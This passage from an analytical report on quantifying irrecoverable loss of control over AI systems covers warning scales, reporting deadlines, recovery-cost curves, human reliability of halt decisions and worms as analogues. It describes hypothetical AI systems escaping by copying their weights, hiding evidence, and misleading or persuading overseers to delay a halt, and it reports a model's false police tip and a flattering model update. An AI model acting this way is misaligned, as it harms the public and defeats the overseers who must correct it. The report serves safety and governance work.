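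Tkeshelashvili and colleagues have found indications of all seven indicators, in experiments or in real use. The time to respond therefore can't be counted from the first appearance of an indicator somewhere in the world, because it would already have started. Their warning scale depends on how common and how serious the cases are. At level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. Signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

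Ritika Verma, a co-author, explains in the interview that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people could, in theory, still reverse the situation, so it is the part of the scale closest to the end of the time people have to respond. But the scale relies on incidents that people have noticed, and a single well-hidden copy of a system could make the loss of control irreversible while the public evidence still pointed to level 2. The paper cautions that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that at critical levels the time between detection and intervention may be too short for containment.

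Somani and colleagues find weaknesses in all three steps of a response. For detection, experts don't agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. Governments depend mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. For decisions, companies' published safety frameworks take no consistent approach to escalation. Ordinary defences such as firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to carry those decisions out.

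The report recommends that developers write clear escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. If developers also timed the practice exercises, they could replace the invented averages in the formula with measurements, though people may respond faster in a drill than when they aren't expecting trouble.

### Which reporting deadlines could help recovery

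California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Companies can also sign up to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which has its own deadlines.

The California and EU deadlines start only when the developer finds out about an incident, so they don't speed up detection. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline of this kind would have applied only to the time after detection, which was the shortest part of the delay.

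The table's deadlines come from the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code. The New York entry, which applies from 1 January 2027, comes from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
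| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Recovery |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Recovery |
| New York | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Recovery, if the incident is still going on |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including weights leaving secure storage without authorisation | 5 days | Recovery, especially the search for copies |
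| EU Code | A death | 10 days | Mostly learning |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | Learning |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or certain breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days | Learning |

The last column is a judgement and doesn't come from the rules. None of these deadlines would help anyone interrupt a copy that takes 2.2 hours. If the copy takes 11.6 days and the developer notices it after one day, a report within five days would reach the authorities more than five days before the copy finished. A 15-day report would arrive after it was complete.

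Reports can also help after the weights have left. In the earlier example of escaped copies, help from cloud companies and governments raised the chance of recovery from 1% to 30%, but governments can help only if they know about the escape. This makes the EU's five-day rule especially useful. A reasonable suspicion that its model was involved is enough for a developer to report. The first report must include what the developer has done and any action it recommends to the authorities. The analysis of root causes can come later, in updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These later reports mainly help people prevent future incidents.

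California's 24-hour rule requires a warning to the police or another authority that could act, but only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. An escape that has hurt nobody usually doesn't qualify, which limits how much the rule helps. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover a hack involving OpenAI.

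In October 2026, three US federal agencies published guidance that comes closer to what a response needs. According to Hoefer, it covers agents whose significant uninstructed actions compromise their operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, and it provides a channel for reporting near misses. But it is voluntary. A White House task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and in October it put a defence official in charge of designing a way for them to do so.

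## Could the cost of recovery replace a yes-or-no line?

When a response window closes, people often still have plans that could work but can't afford them. In the earlier example of escaped copies, the plan most likely to work was to shut down most of the world's large data centres for a month, and only the $10 billion ceiling ruled it out. Most losses of control could be reversed at some price, so an analyst could estimate that price instead of classifying each loss as recoverable or irrecoverable.

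### What people would pay for

Part of the recovery cost is lost service, because halting a system ends the useful work it was doing. Stix and colleagues mention that people might also have to replace critical servers to stop an AI system. Shutting down infrastructure to stop the system can hurt people who never used it, such as patients whose hospital keeps its records in a data centre that is shut down. Finally, the system may keep doing damage until recovery succeeds.

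Adding the system's own damage to the recovery cost needs care, because an intermediate metric is meant to avoid estimating harm. The ceiling C, as defined earlier, covers only the resources recovery uses and the damage recovery does, so an analyst who adds the system's damage to the cost has to count it towards the ceiling too.

Delay makes recovery more expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escaped system has 40 copies, that their number doubles every week, and that finding and deleting each copy costs $50,000. Recovery costs $2 million on the first day, $2 billion after ten weeks and $10 billion after 86 days. (The growth would slow once the system ran short of computers.) Under a yes-or-no test with a $10 billion ceiling, control would count as recoverable on both day 1 and day 85, although the cost would have risen about 4,000-fold. Stix and colleagues cite evidence that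 blackouts, heatwaves and recessions also tend to cost more the longer they last, though the effect is gentler.

Dependence on the system matters as much as delay. In July 2024, for example, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out an update to its security software that made Windows computers crash. Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, told Congress on the company's behalf that the update contained an extra input for which the software had no rule. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but this did little for computers that had already crashed. Staff had to repair them by hand, one at a time, until the company introduced an automated method three days later. After ten days, about 99% of the affected software was running again.

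The update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The damage was still widespread because many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), by Parametrix, a firm that insures against such outages, estimates that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion. Average losses ranged from $6 million per manufacturer to $143 million per airline, according to Claims Journal (2024).

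The same fault affected airlines very differently. Claims Journal later reported that disruption at the other major American carriers eased the next day, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend another $170 million on passengers' expenses and crews. Parametrix found that companies relying on physical computers generally took longer to recover than those using cloud services. A developer's customers can therefore make recovery cheaper by keeping a way to work without the system, even if the developer changes nothing.

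Nobody lost control of an AI system in this outage, and the crashed computers did not resist repair, so the outage is useful mainly as a rough guide to the middle of the range of recovery costs. The $5.4 billion figure is below the hypothetical $10 billion ceiling, but it leaves out smaller companies, other countries and knock-on effects, so the full cost may well have been above the ceiling.

### From a line to a curve

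Let K be the cost of the cheapest plan that uses only permitted actions and has at least probability p of regaining control by the deadline. If no plan is good enough at any price, K is infinite. Because K changes with delay, the analyst records the highest value it reaches before people regain control. The curve is then

F(c) = the number of losses of control per developer-year for which K > c.

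F(c) falls or stays level as c rises, because every loss that costs more than $10 billion to reverse also costs more than $1 billion. Insurers call this an exceedance curve, but applying it to loss of control is new.

The yes-or-no metric is a single point on this curve. Under the earlier definition, a loss is irrecoverable when K > C, so the frequency of irrecoverable loss is F(C). Choosing the ceiling C means choosing which point on the curve to report.

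Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers each run one system. System A is a coding assistant that often slips out of its users' control but is never very expensive to stop. In 1,000 developer-years, it would produce 50 losses of control that cost $100 million each to reverse, eight that cost $2 billion each and two that cost $20 billion each. Over the same period, System B, which runs payments for many of a continent's banks, would produce three losses that cost $2 billion each, one that costs $20 billion and one that costs $3 trillion.

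| Recovery would cost more than | System A, losses per 1,000 developer-years | System B, losses per 1,000 developer-years |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 60 | 5 |
| $1 billion | 10 | 5 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 2 |
| $100 billion | 0 | 1 |
| $1 trillion | 0 | 1 |

With a ceiling of $10 billion, both systems score two. A ceiling of $1 billion would make A look twice as bad as B, and a ceiling of $100 billion would make A look perfect. The area under each curve is the average recovery cost, which is $61 million per developer-year for A and about $3 billion for B. The yes-or-no metric with a $10 billion ceiling therefore rates the two systems equally, although B's average recovery cost is about 50 times A's.

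### Apollo's persistence scale

The persistence scale that Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research used to sort their scenarios is the closest published relative of this curve. Persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt, covers both the system's further actions and any harmful process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. To put a number on persistence, they estimate a scenario's economic impact and convert the result to a score:

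persistence = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

An impact of $1 scores 0, and one of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The lower boundary for loss of control, $1.4 billion, scores 100 × log₁₀(1.4 billion) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion) = 62.

The logarithmic scale can show a $30 billion disaster and a $550 trillion one on the same graph, but it also makes enormous differences look small. A disaster half as costly as the worst on the scale scores 98, and a rise from 62 to 68 represents an increase from $1.4 billion to more than $10 billion. Averaging the scores would therefore badly underestimate the average cost.

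A bigger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for persistence and severity, the two axes of their graph. They explain that published scenarios seldom include enough detail to price persistence separately, and they believe the two measures are nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted. But using the same number on both axes puts every scenario on the diagonal, so the graph can't show whether severe events are also hard to stop.

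A persistence score based on dollar damage can easily fail to reflect how hard recovery would be. The CrowdStrike outage, which cost $5.4 billion, would score 66 for persistence, and so would an explosion that did the same damage in one second. An idle copy of a dangerous AI system on an unknown server would score close to zero until it did some damage, however hard it was to find. The dollar figure also measures what a disaster costs, including its knock-on effects, whereas recovery cost is what people would have to give up to regain control.

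Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may not be the best proxy and invite others to refine the method. They chose not to estimate how likely any scenario is, so their work can supply the costs for the curve but not the frequencies.

### When more money stops helping

The most drastic recovery measures would damage whole countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice: setting off nuclear weapons in space to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. The paper considers only an extreme case, in which the system has spread around the world, or probably will, and threatens a catastrophe.

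Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. Shutting down the internet would severely disrupt finance, public safety and the control of infrastructure, which depend on it. At best it would contain the AI system, and people would then have to organise the system's removal without the internet. A pulse might damage people's ability to respond more than it damages the system, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for an attack and retaliate. The AI tools would do less collateral damage, but they are speculative, and people might lose control of them as well.

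Vermeer gives no dollar figures, but the analysis matters for the shape of the curve. In the example of the escaped copies, a more expensive plan had a better chance of success. But if the most drastic plans destroy the power grids and networks that responders rely on, spending more could *lower* the chance of recovery. For some losses, no plan at any price would then reach the standard p, so K would be infinite. The curve would level off above zero, at the frequency of losses that no amount of money could reverse.

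A continuous measure therefore doesn't fully remove the yes-or-no question. It is unknown how high the curve would level off. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and argues that governments would have more options if they had planned together before a crisis. Such planning could make recovery possible in some cases that would otherwise fail at any cost.

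### Objections to pricing recovery

Money is a poor measure of death and suffering. Apollo's scale puts human extinction at its top value of $550 trillion, which is less than $70,000 for each of roughly eight billion people. The CrowdStrike outage raises the same problem on a smaller scale. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used scans of hospital networks from outside and reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% of outages lasted more than two days. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. The study could not determine whether any patients were harmed. Parametrix's estimate of $1.9 billion for large healthcare companies covers only the companies' own losses,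 so it leaves out any harm to patients.

An analyst can partly meet this objection by drawing separate curves for money, deaths and people left without essential services. Stix and colleagues suggest other units, such as a score between 0 and 1 for how badly an event affects each person's health. Lost freedom is harder to measure because it has no accepted unit. But the definition of irrecoverable loss includes a list of permitted actions, A, and a regulator could leave mass surveillance or indefinite emergency rule off it. A plan that depended on either would then not count as a way to recover, even if it required little money and caused few deaths. Whoever sets the ceiling C for a yes-or-no metric has to make these judgements too.

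The far end of the curve also dominates any average. In the example, a single $3 trillion loss accounts for 99% of system B's average cost. If the analyst has underestimated its frequency by a factor of three, the true average is nearly three times the estimate. If there is even a small chance that K is infinite, the average is infinite and can't be used to compare systems. An analyst also can't safely extend the curve upwards from ordinary outages, because in those the computers don't adapt to what the repair teams do.

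This is a strong objection to regulating the average, but a weaker one to using the curve, which a regulator can read at several costs without averaging. The yes-or-no metric is still more robust in one respect, because it requires estimating only how often recovery would cost more than $10 billion, not whether the worst case would cost $300 billion or $3 trillion.

The clearest advantage of a line is that it is easier to enforce. A developer either meets a single limit or doesn't, but with a curve it could argue that good results at one cost make up for bad results at another. A regulator can deal with this by setting limits at a few costs and requiring developers to meet all of them. Suppose it allows at most ten losses of control per 1,000 developer-years that cost more than $1 billion to reverse, two that cost more than $10 billion, and 0.1 that cost more than $100 billion. System A meets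 all three limits, but System B exceeds the last one tenfold. American nuclear guidelines similarly set one frequency for core damage and a stricter one for a large early release.

Each added limit needs its own evidence, though, and evidence is scarcest at the highest costs. Drills and ordinary outages could help an analyst estimate how often recovery would cost more than $1 billion, but they provide little evidence about losses above $100 billion. A regulator could reasonably start with one enforceable limit, at the ceiling C, and require developers to publish the rest of the curve with its uncertainties. It could add a limit at a higher cost once analysts can estimate that part of the curve well enough to tell a system like A from one like B.

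## How reliably would people decide to halt or retrain a system?

An affordable plan for regaining control is useless if nobody decides to carry it out. In the invented event tree, the probability that people would order a halt after detecting an escape attempt was 0.9, but no evidence supported that number. Nuclear engineers estimate such probabilities with human reliability analysis (HRA). Its main result is a human error probability, the chance that people fail to take a needed action correctly and in time.

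Reactor studies include the operators because some safety measures work only if someone starts them. For example, if the steam generators that normally remove the reactor's heat run out of water, the crew can still cool the core by letting hot coolant out through a valve and pumping cold water in, a procedure called bleed and feed. Operators can also make an accident worse, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water that the core needed.

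### From THERP to IDHEAS

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), whose handbook dates from 1983, treats an operator rather like a piece of equipment. The analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, looks up an error rate for each step, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress.

THERP also accounts for cases where one person's mistake makes another's more likely. Suppose two managers would each fail to order a halt 10% of the time. If they judge independently, both fail 1% of the time. If the second tends to follow the first, THERP's formula for high dependence puts the second manager's chance of failing after the first has failed at (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.55. Both then fail 5.5% of the time, so the second manager adds much less protection than an independent one would.

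SPAR-H, a quicker method that the NRC uses in its plant models, starts from a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis or 0.001 for action. The analyst adjusts this rate with multipliers for up to eight factors, including available time, stress, complexity, training and the quality of procedures. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) points out that the method's handbook, NUREG/CR-6883, doesn't clearly explain where the multipliers come from. Most of them derive from THERP.

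The NRC's newer family of methods is the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). According to Chang, Xing and DeJesus Segarra, in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, the agency developed it in response to tests of the older methods and to the Fukushima accident. IDHEAS calculates two probabilities: P_t, that people need more time than they have, and P_c, that they fail for some other reason. The overall human error probability is

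1 − (1 − P_t)(1 − P_c).

If people are too late 32% of the time, as in the earlier response-window example, and fail in 10% of the remaining cases, they fail 39% of the time overall.

The starting value for P_c depends on how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Another 17 conditions can adjust it, and their effects add up instead of multiplying. For example, working through a long but straightforward procedure has a base error probability of 0.001, and having no colleague to check the work raises it by 10%, to 0.0011. The numbers draw on more than 300 sources, including simulator exercises and maintenance records. The NRC is now moving its plant models from SPAR-H to a version of IDHEAS in phases.

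### Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting

In IDHEAS, the NRC also distinguishes between human failures in detection (noticing cues or gathering information), understanding (making sense of that information), decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams.

Suppose an AI developer's monitoring system flags unusual outgoing traffic at night. Someone has to see the warning, work out that the traffic is a copy of the model's weights and not a routine backup, decide that this justifies a halt, and cut the connection. If the copy is going to a rented server, the developer also has to coordinate with a cloud company. A louder alarm makes the warning easier to notice, but it doesn't help if the engineer who sees it assumes the traffic is a backup.

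According to Chang and colleagues, conflicting goals make decisions harder, and a complex or ambiguous chain of authorisation makes coordination harder. Both problems could easily arise at an AI company.

### A SPAR-H estimate for ordering a halt

"Diagnosis" in SPAR-H covers both understanding a situation and deciding what to do, so its estimate for diagnosis can replace the invented event tree's 0.1 chance that people detect an attempt but nobody orders a halt. Detecting the attempt and carrying out the halt remain separate steps.

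Diagnosis starts at 0.01. Barely adequate time multiplies this by 10, high stress by 2 and high complexity by 5. Together these make 100, which would give a human error probability of 1, or certain failure. When at least three factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore applies a correction. If B is the base rate and M is the product of the multipliers, the human error probability is

B × M ÷ (B × (M − 1) + 1) = 0.01 × 100 ÷ (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 0.50.

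The following table adds one condition at a time. The multipliers are SPAR-H's, but applying them to an AI developer is a new construction.

| Condition added | Chance that nobody orders a halt | Total irrecoverable losses per developer-year |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary conditions) | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Barely adequate time (×10) | 0.10 | 0.0033 |
| High stress (×2) | 0.20 | 0.0042 |
| High complexity (×5) | 0.50 | 0.0067 |
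| Misleading instruments (×50) | 0.98 | 0.0108 |

If barely adequate time is the only difficulty, the probability that people fail to decide to halt or retrain the system is 0.1, the figure already in the tree. Adding stress and complexity about doubles the total risk of losing control, from 0.0033 to 0.0067. The total can't exceed 0.011 even if people always make the wrong decision, because in this example a system tries to escape only once in a hundred developer-years and other routes add only 0.001.

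Using SPAR-H with the response-window formula can count lateness twice, because SPAR-H applies a multiplier when time is short and the formula already calculates the chance of being too late. An analyst who uses both should leave out the multiplier of 10, which lowers the 0.50 to 0.10.

### Predictions against real crews

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) compared such estimates with the performance of fourteen crews of licensed operators, who responded to simulated accidents at a research laboratory in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often the crews would fail, without seeing the results. Each accident had an ordinary version and a more complex one.

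In one simulated accident, a tube broke inside a steam generator, and the crew had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it. Without the radiation readings that would normally help, 7 of the 14 crews failed. One team of analysts had estimated the probability of failure at 0.02. Every crew failed another task, for which a team had estimated a failure probability of 0.025.

In the second accident, the steam generators lost their water supply. The rule for starting bleed and feed depended on the water level, but in the complex version two of the three level readings were wrong. Of the ten crews with usable results, seven started bleed and feed too late to prevent the generators from drying out. The displays showed the trend, but the crews were focused on a procedure for restoring the water supply and did not question the level readings.

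All seven of those crews started bleed and feed before the core would have been damaged. Most analysts had used THERP's dependence rules, under which one failure makes the next more likely, and their estimates for this second chance were too pessimistic. People sometimes recover from a mistake because the situation has become clearer. This gives some hope for AI incidents, if there is time for a second attempt and the system isn't hiding the evidence.

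Even without the highest and lowest estimates, predictions for the same task differed by a factor of about 100 on average in the first accident and slightly more than 10 in the second. No method consistently gave cautious estimates, so a regulator couldn't treat any one method's results as a safe upper limit.

Two teams using SPAR-H classified the same kinds of problems differently, and both could defend their choices from the same handbook. One classed most of the tasks as pure action, because the crews were following procedures, and treated misleading instruments as added complexity. The other gave more weight to diagnosis and treated misleading instruments as an equipment fault, which has a much larger multiplier. For a halt decision with barely adequate time and high stress, the first approach gives an error probability of 0.09 and the second gives 0.91.

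A later study, reported in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014), addressed some of the Halden study's weaknesses by letting analysts visit an American plant and interview its trainers. Four crews took part, and nine teams of analysts predicted how they would perform. All four crews failed the hardest task, and three failed the second hardest. None failed the two easier tasks, though only three crews attempted the easiest. Most teams ranked the tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty, and the estimates of teams using the same method were usually within a factor of ten of each other. But many teams underestimated the difficulty of the hardest task.

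In its full report on the American study, the NRC adds that teams with similar numbers sometimes had quite different reasons for them, which it takes as a sign that the methods are not very reliable. Agreement between two analysts is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

The crews' failure rates can't be treated as accident rates, because the researchers chose some scenarios for their difficulty and sometimes set stricter standards for success than an ordinary risk assessment would. The studies are better evidence of how well analysts predict failures. Analysts can usually tell an easy task from a hard one, but they tend to underestimate how often people fail when the evidence is misleading, which is the condition that matters most if an AI system is deceiving its operators.

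### Why an AI company differs from a control room

The nuclear methods assume trained crews, written procedures and alarms with known meanings. Reactor operators also practise in simulators and can shut down the reactor without asking the company's executives. At an AI developer, the executives might have to decide, perhaps for the first time, using evidence that their experts interpret differently. The company could lose customers and help a competitor by halting. None of SPAR-H's eight factors represents lost revenue. IDHEAS can include conflicting goals, but its data come mostly from people operating equipment that has no goals of its own.

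The system might also be advising the people who have to decide. If it writes the incident summary, it could leave out the most important log entry. It could also persuade an executive to wait another hour for more data and, unlike a broken gauge, produce a new explanation when people become suspicious. Nobody has measured how much this would change the human error probability, and SPAR-H's multiplier of 50 for misleading instruments is only a stand-in.

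Three real incidents show where such decisions can fail, although only one involved an AI model. We can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody counts the times people stopped a system promptly and little happened.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers, and old code on that server sent unintended orders to the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading opened. The firm had not set up these emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

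Once trading began, the staff knew something was wrong but tried to find the cause while the system kept running. They misdiagnosed the fault and removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers send unintended orders too. The firm had no procedure for such an incident. The fault was costing roughly $10 million a minute, so cutting the connection to the market first would have been much cheaper. People often don't need to understand a fault before they stop the system, and an organisation that requires a diagnosis first adds a step at which it can fail.

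At Fukushima, the difficulty was over who had the authority to decide. On 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami, workers were running out of fresh water to cool reactor 1. The plant manager, Masao Yoshida, prepared to use seawater, which would permanently ruin the reactor. An explosion damaged the hoses and delayed pumping until just after 7 p.m. Soon after, an executive of the plant's owner, TEPCO, called from the prime minister's office and told Yoshida to stop because the government had not yet approved the plan. Officials were discussing whether seawater might restart the chain reaction.

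Yoshida quietly told his staff to keep pumping, then loudly ordered them to stop so that headquarters would hear it over the video link. Because the pumping continued, the explosion caused more of that evening's delay than the politicians did, and the fuel had already begun to melt the previous night. But the formal decision was to stop cooling the reactor, and the workers continued only because Yoshida disobeyed. An AI developer can't count on someone disobeying a bad order. An engineer who halted a profitable system against orders might be right and still lose the job, and the same freedom to disobey would let an engineer keep a dangerous system running.

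OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is closer to a decision to halt or retrain a system. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the trial, which were easier to measure and also favoured the launch. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

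OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on the 27th to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the earlier version on the 28th. Restoring it took about a day, so the withdrawal was complete at least three days after the release was. That is fairly quick for a product fault, but longer than the 48-hour response window in the earlier example. Users were also posting examples of the behaviour in public, and a working earlier version was ready. The company might lack these advantages in a worse case.

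Without an earlier version, the company would have had to halt the service or retrain the model. Retraining requires more diagnosis than halting, because people have to know what they want to correct. It can also take weeks, and people must then judge whether the new model has really changed or only behaves better in tests. An analyst should therefore estimate separately how reliably people would make each decision. Where possible, people should halt or contain the system first and decide about retraining afterwards.

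### Learning from drills

A developer could hold unannounced drills to replace some of the borrowed multipliers with its own measurements. A useful drill would include what makes the real decision hard, such as an absent executive, experts who disagree, a large customer who would lose service, and reassuring advice from the AI system. Observers should record separately whether people noticed the problem, understood it, ordered a halt, and carried it out.

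Drills give only a rough estimate of the failure probability unless there are many of them. The NRC calculated that 14 attempts without a failure are consistent with a failure probability from about 0.01% to 13%. A developer that succeeded in all 14 drills therefore couldn't rule out the 10% failure probability in the event tree. It would need about 300 successful drills in a row, all under similar conditions, to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1%. Drills are more useful for finding which step fails, since even one failure can reveal a specific problem, such as nobody on the night shift knowing whom to call.

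### Pre-agreed triggers and named authority

People can make part of the decision in advance by agreeing on a trigger, an observation that requires a halt whatever its cause. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry introduced procedures based on symptoms, so crews could respond to a falling water level before they knew why it was falling. An AI developer might commit to cutting outgoing connections once a set amount of data has left the machines that hold the weights.

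SPAR-H halves the human error probability for diagnosis when such a procedure exists. If the trigger also removes the high complexity from the example, the chance that nobody orders a halt falls from 0.50 to

0.01 × 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.10,

and total losses fall from 0.0067 back to 0.0033 per developer-year. That is probably optimistic. The crews at Halden had a trigger for bleed and feed, and seven of the ten missed it because the readings were wrong. A developer's trigger should therefore use measurements that the AI system can't alter, such as data counts from separate network equipment.

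Someone also needs the authority to act on the trigger. The company could name a person on each shift who may halt the system without asking permission, and promise not to punish an honest mistake. This would fill the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in companies' published safety policies. Executives could still decide when to restart the system, which is usually less urgent.

### Paying for false alarms

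The person with that authority will hesitate if halts are expensive and most alarms are false. Suppose a halt costs F, and failing to halt when the danger is real costs L. If a halt prevents the whole loss, it is worth ordering when the probability that the danger is real exceeds

F ÷ (F + L).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a halt costs $20 million and a missed danger costs $2 billion. The company should then halt whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 1%, which means accepting up to 99 unnecessary halts for each necessary one. But if the company would bear only $100 million of the loss, with the public bearing the rest, its threshold rises to 17%. Even honest executives who calculate correctly could then wait much longer than the public would want. Making the company liable for more of the damage would bring its threshold closer to the public's.

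In the event tree, a system tries to escape 0.01 times a year and people detect nine in ten of those attempts, so there are 0.009 true alarms a year. If there is also one false alarm a month, only about one alarm in 1,300 is real. This is far below the 1% threshold, so a full halt after every alarm would not be worthwhile. To justify halting every time, the developer would have to cut false alarms to less than one a year, which might cause it to miss real attempts.

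Another option is a cheaper first response. If cutting the system's outside connections for an hour costs $1 million and would also prevent the loss, the threshold falls to one in 2,001, and the developer can afford to cut them after every alarm. A rule could then keep the connections closed until a named person agrees to reopen them, so the system would stay contained if executives couldn't decide what to do.

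## What does software that escaped its authors show?

Most of the probabilities in the examples so far are invented, because reviewers have no record of irrecoverable losses of control. For a new kind of event, forecasters often use reference-class reasoning. They pick a group of similar past cases and use the event's frequency in that group, called the base rate, as a first estimate. They then adjust it for whatever makes the new case different. Insurers do this when they base a new driver's first premium mostly on the accidents of other drivers of the same age.

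The answer depends on which past cases the forecaster uses for comparison. For an AI system that has copied itself to computers its developer can't reach, computer worms are probably the closest match with a long record. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, defines a worm as a program that can run independently and send a fully working version of itself to other machines. A worm's copies run on strangers' computers, its author seldom has a list of them, and many owners may have to act before the last copy stops. Escaped model weights would create the same problems. Faulty updates like CrowdStrike's are a worse match because they don't copy themselves.

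### Six worms

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wanted to show how weak the security of computer networks was. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he designed his worm to spread widely without drawing attention. It checked whether each computer it reached was already running a copy. Morris worried that administrators would make their computers falsely report one, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would check the same computer. So many copies accumulated that machines around the United States slowed or crashed.

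Within hours of its release on 2 November 1988, the worm had reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers on the Internet, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Spafford puts the share below 5%, which would be at most half as many. When Morris saw this, he and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but it had clogged the network so badly that the message took more than a day to get through. Other people stopped the worm, starting with researchers at Berkeley, who published the first countermeasures in less than 12 hours. Most sites had removed it after two days, and monitors recorded the last attempted infection in early December.

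Nobody identified who wrote the SQL Slammer worm, which appeared on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 computers. The worm carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. Many sites began blocking that traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable computer was already infected.

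Growing from one infected computer to 75,000 takes log₂(75,000) ≈ 16.2 doublings. At 8.5 seconds each, that is 2.3 minutes. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, and at that speed the same growth takes ten hours. People who responded after an hour would find about three copies of the slower worm but would be far too late for the faster one. (Real growth slows down as a worm runs out of computers or network capacity.)

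Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so a restart removed it, but an unpatched computer could catch it again. The security company Kaspersky still ranked it among the most common network attacks eight years after its release. In *Take Back Wednesday*, Ullrich (2016) counted about 50 addresses a day sending probes like Slammer's, compared with 20,000 to 30,000 in 2003 and 2004, but couldn't tell whether any belonged to infected computers. For *Slammer* (APNIC, 2023), the network researcher John Kristoff listened on about 300 widely scattered systems for several weeks and received no Slammer traffic. The worm is probably extinct, though copies could survive on private networks.

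The people who wrote the Conficker worm, first detected in November 2008, wanted a botnet, a large group of infected computers that they could control remotely. Each infected computer tried to contact 250 new Internet addresses a day, and the worm's authors needed to register only one of them to send instructions. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the Rendon Group's study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how software companies, researchers and the bodies that manage Internet addresses worked together to block the addresses first. The worm's authors responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The defenders had less than three weeks to coordinate with more than 100 countries. They mostly kept the authors out, but a few mistakes let the authors update nearly a million computers.

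Conficker's authors abandoned it after losing access, but its copies kept running. The Conficker Working Group counted more than seven million infected Internet addresses in October 2009, according to eWeek. The number of infected computers was probably lower, because one computer can appear under several addresses. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected after six years. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference, and infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

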